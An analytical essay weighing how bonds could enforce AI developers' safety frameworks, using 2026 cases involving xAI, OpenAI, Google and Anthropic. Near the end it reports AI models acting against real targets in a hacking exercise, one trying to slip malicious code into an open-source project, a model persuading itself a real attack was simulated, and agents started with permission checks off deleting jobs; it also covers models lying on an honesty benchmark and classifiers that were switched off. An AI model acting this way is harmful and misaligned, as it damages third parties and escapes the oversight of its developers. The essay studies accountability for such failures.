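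In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the benchmark. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher counters that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own.

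xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported score of 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the threshold, which is a limit on lying. If the model had been honest only 49 per cent of the time, it could have lied 51 per cent of the time and failed. The accusation about Grok Code Fast 1 makes sense only if 71.9 per cent is a rate of lying, so the 49 per cent is probably one too. On that reading, Grok 4.1 Thinking passed.

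OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on a later page it conceded that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

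On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model more time to reason. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. Google does not confirm this in the replies quoted in the article.

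### Eleven months without the classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic began protecting its most capable models with classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker that it plans for. A setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations.

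Anthropic later had another model search every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62 conversations but weaker evidence about the 378. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job doing this kind of testing with a vendor. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time.

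The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and warned that other such problems were now more likely to exist. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critic's commentary on the company's document, agrees with the warning and suggests that anyone who claimed to have got past the classifiers had probably found a route where they did not run, rather than a clever way of fooling them.

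### Whether Anthropic broke a written commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force for most of those eleven months. It required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and for any model for which the company could not rule out that ability. Anthropic could give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards, but only if it demonstrated that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, would provide "equivalent levels of assurance".

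Anthropic explained how it met these requirements in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It said it manually vetted users who were exempt from the classifiers, examining whether their organisations were legitimate and how they protected information. It also described ongoing tests of whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products.

The contractors do not fit this description. Vendors had vetted them, often badly, and the logging was off. Anthropic seems to have breached the plain text of the requirement for equivalent controls.

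Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that Version 2.2 mostly obliges it to evaluate its safeguards and make a case that they are good enough, which it did in May 2025. It interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, not complete protection against every route. It also anticipated that the classifiers might sometimes fail, though it expected this to be rare. An adjudicator would probably still find a breach, because an eleven-month absence is hard to describe as an outage, and the case Anthropic made for exempt users did not cover 50,000 people it had not vetted.

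The Next Web reports that the classifiers were off, but not that the company admitted breaking its policy. Version 3.0 replaced Version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, so an adjudicator would need to consider the last two months under Version 3.0. The first nine months would be enough for a breach.

### What each developer would have lost

The table assumes that the critics are right in the disputed cases. If they are wrong, the developer loses nothing under any rule.

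| Case | Status | Any deviation | Materiality | Cure | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluations three days late | Admitted | $1,000m | $0 | $0 | $3m |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | Disputed | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49% | Probably no breach | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards | Disputed | $1,000m | $1,000m | $0 | $200m |
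| Google: Deep Think without new evaluations | Alleged | $1,000m | $1,000m | $0 | $476m |
| Anthropic: no classifiers for eleven months | Failure admitted, breach not | $1,000m | $1,000m | $0 | $250m |

Some entries depend on further assumptions. One is that OpenAI adds the safeguards after 30 days without them and within ten days of a notice. Another is that Google skips four weeks of testing, then repairs the breach by publishing evaluations with the new model card. A third is that Anthropic switches on the classifiers within ten days of discovering the problem and reports it to the adjudicator within 21 days.

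The cure rule is much too lenient in the last three cases. Google would pay nothing for a week in which the public used an untested model, and Anthropic would pay nothing for eleven months without a safeguard. These results support the earlier argument for a charge that the developer still owes after fixing the problem, and for ending the developer's right to cure missing tests once it releases the model.

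### Deliberate delays and small breaches that add up

The late evaluations are the clearest argument against the any-deviation rule, under which Anthropic would forfeit $1,000 million for a delay that may have improved the tests. But the materiality test and the schedule could also be harsh. If Anthropic's staff knew they were about to miss the deadline and chose to finish the work properly, the breach was deliberate. Anthropic would then forfeit the whole bond under the materiality test, or the minimum of $200 million under the schedule.

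One remedy is to let a developer ask the adjudicator for an extension before the deadline. Anthropic could have requested three more days and explained why, and the adjudicator could have refused if a release was close.

Treating three small deviations in a year as one material breach worked well in the earlier calculations, but it creates another difficulty here. Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls in its first year, though it considers the policy ambiguous on two of them, the interval and the replacement tests. An adjudicator could therefore count two, three or four, and Anthropic would lose the whole bond if the count reached three. The schedule would charge $3 million for the interval shortfall and $1 million for each of the other three, so Anthropic could save at most $4 million by winning both arguments.

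A cure period cannot help with one of the shortfalls, because Anthropic had promised something it did not know how to do. It explained that its methods could not give confident predictions about the promised safety margin. Before the parties sign a bond, someone should check that the developer can keep each promise.

### Disputes that a milder penalty cannot settle

Under all four rules, xAI forfeits the whole bond for Grok Code Fast 1 if the 50 per cent limit covered coding models, and nothing if it did not. A materiality test does not help, because nobody disputes that 71.9 per cent is far above 50. The parties disagree about which models the limit covers, which they could have settled in one sentence when they drafted the bond.

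OpenAI's defence raises a harder problem because it makes the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not reliably measure. If a developer has to add a safeguard only after someone proves that the model has this ability, it may never have to add one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a better default, which required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. A bond could apply the same default to every condition that triggers a safeguard.

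The bond also has to prevent the developer from deciding what unclear wording means. Under Anthropic's Version 2.2, when the text is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. That may be sensible for running a company, but with $1,000 million at stake, both would have a strong reason to prefer the reading that costs the company less. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and an adjudicator could do the same. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, though some might make narrower promises instead.

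Settling the question before release would be better still, but Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to do this. If OpenAI could have asked an adjudicator whether the safeguards applied, it would have known the cost of releasing the model without them. If nobody thought to ask, but the developer had a reasonable argument for its reading, the free cure suggested earlier for a newly clarified clause would be fair.

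The schedule gives a developer in such a dispute some reason to add the safeguards quickly. If OpenAI lost, each day without them would cost it another $5 million, whereas under the any-deviation rule it would already have risked the whole bond on the first day.

In Google's case, the main uncertainty is about facts. An assessor inside the company could find out which model Deep Think was using and when staff tested it. Google may have kept its promise even if Gallagher is right about the model, because the quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, not to publish them. If a bond required publication before release, a model card published a week after launch would count as a withheld report and cost $450 million.

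Because Google's framework uses the word "material", the adjudicator would have to decide whether the improvement in performance was material before finding a deviation, even under the any-deviation rule. The rise from 31.1 to 84.6 per cent suggests that it was, although some of the gain may have come from the extra time Deep Think takes on each problem. An any-deviation rule removes arguments about seriousness only if the promises contain no qualifiers like "material".

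### One point inside the limit

If Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49 per cent of the time, xAI stayed within the limit it had promised, and no forfeiture rule should punish it. The public may still feel cheated by a model that lies almost half the time, but the weakness is in the limit xAI chose, and a penalty can only enforce that limit.

But a result so close to the threshold could be due to measurement error. Suppose the test has 1,000 independent questions and a model's true rate of lying is 51 per cent. The model would still pass by chance, scoring 50 per cent or less, about 27 per cent of the time. If the developer could take the test five times with fresh questions and publish the best result, the chance of passing would be about 80 per cent. With $1,000 million depending on one percentage point, a developer would have a strong reason to keep retesting.

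The bond should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and use the average. It could also set the pass mark lower than the level the parties worry about. With a pass mark of 45 per cent, the model with a true rate of 51 per cent would almost never pass by luck. Developers would then aim for 44 per cent, but a model that just passed would be safely below 50.

Neither measure would stop a developer from training a model to do well on this test without making it more honest elsewhere. To prevent that, an assessor would need similar questions that the developer had never seen.

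### A serious gap that the developer reports

The rules that separate serious breaches from small ones give very different results for the classifier gap. Under the materiality test, the developer would forfeit the whole bond. Anthropic's correction is the best evidence that the gap was material, because the company changed its published assessment of an earlier risk once it knew about the gap. A reasonable outside researcher would also have wanted to know about it.

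A test based on harm could reach the opposite conclusion, since staff found no clear misuse, and so could Anthropic's internal rule. Version 2.2 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to notify the board promptly of violations that posed "material risk", but those with minimal additional risk could wait for a quarterly summary. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, so by its own assessment the report to the board could have waited for the summary.

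Under the schedule, the charge for a missing safeguard uses up the whole bond after 190 days. The gap lasted about 335 days, so Anthropic would lose the full $1,000 million, or $250 million with the discount for self-reporting. Applying the discount before the 100 per cent limit, rather than after it, would give about $431 million.

Even a $250 million charge may be too high to encourage disclosure. The setting had disabled the logging, so outsiders had little chance of finding the gap. If that chance was one in ten, Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning would limit the charge for a reported breach to $100 million, a discount of 90 per cent instead of 75. Anthropic disclosed the gap when it had no bond to lose, and a badly designed bond might have discouraged it from doing so.

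The bond also has to define self-reporting. Anthropic closed the gap in April and published its account in mid-August, so it would have missed the 21-day limit unless it had told the adjudicator privately. How a company discovers a breach might also matter. In April, Anthropic received an outside tip about another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their work. For about two weeks they had access to one of those models, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers. The Next Web does not say whether the tip led Anthropic to the larger gap. A bond should probably still give the discount if the tip did not mention the breach, because otherwise a company that received a warning would have less reason to look further.

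Routine compliance checks might well have missed the problem. Version 2.2 provided for an outside review roughly once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of the results. Such a reviewer would be much more likely to notice that an evaluation was three days late than that a safeguard was off. Assessors for a bond should instead send harmless test requests through every route to a model, including those that contractors and employees use, and check whether the classifiers respond.

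### Commitments loosened after a breach

After missing a three-month deadline by three days, Anthropic doubled the interval, arguing that the shorter one had forced teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones. That reason is plausible, and the change may have improved the tests, but the new policy also made the duty harder to enforce. An adjudicator could check the old deadline against a calendar. Under the new policy, a full assessment was due after six months' worth of improvements to a model had built up, and the work was "ideally" to finish within about a month. A developer that took two months would have a good argument that it had not breached the policy.

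A harsh penalty would give companies more reason to rewrite their promises this way. If three late days had cost $1 billion, any sensible company would have loosened the promise as far as it could. If they had cost $3 million, it might have kept the deadline and budgeted for an occasional delay.

Developers may also change a threshold before they have clearly crossed it. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted to track the danger better. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August risk report concludes that the company's models may provide significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A bond tied to the older wording might have required stronger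 protections.

*Anthropic Risk Report* argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why it does not. The report also says that developers must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but it calls for a much higher bar when a change responds to an approaching event. A bond could meet both concerns by applying the old policy until the end of the bond's term. The developer could publish a looser policy at any time, but would still forfeit money for breaching the stricter one until the parties renewed the bond.

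A bond would also have to be tied to the right document. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with it, which defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. If that description is right, a bond tied to the compliance framework might have required no forfeiture for the missing classifiers.

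### Serious incidents that may break no promise

Some of the most alarming events of 2026 would probably have cost a developer nothing under any of the four rules. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity-focused commentary, reports that in ten of the runs the models acted against real targets, in one case trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model carried out the other two. The institute had set up the exercise, so it is unclear what commitment either developer could have broken.

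Anthropic also had incidents in its own tests. A letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office says the earliest occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

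In another failure, Anthropic did not log an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. The company found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

Whether any of these incidents would lead to forfeiture depends on what the developer has promised in its framework. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though cyber incidents account for more of the changes in its latest risk assessment than anything else. To cover such incidents, the parties would have to add promises such as checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet before each run, or logging every agent that can reach sensitive systems. Both are specific enough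 for an assessor to verify.

### How common small breaches are

These cases do not show how often developers break minor commitments. Both admitted failures come from Anthropic, which may reflect its willingness to publish them more than its conduct. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. The other accusations concern prominent releases that a watchdog could examine from outside, but an outsider would rarely see a minor breach such as a missing log entry.

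The earlier calculations assumed 40 commitments, each with a 2 per cent chance of an innocent slip in a year, or 0.8 slips a year on average. Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in the first year of its policy. If that policy had contained 40 checkable commitments, the rate would have been 10 per cent. At that rate, an honest developer would lose its bond under the any-deviation rule in more than 98 per cent of years. But the number 40 is invented, the policy was new, and the company reviewed itself, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

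Developers and assessors could measure how often deviations occur before anyone put $1,000 million at risk. For a trial year, a developer could log every deviation from its framework, let an assessor check a random sample of its commitments for unlogged deviations, and pay only small fixed charges for those either of them found. The parties could then use these counts to set the threshold for a material breach and the charges for deviations below it.
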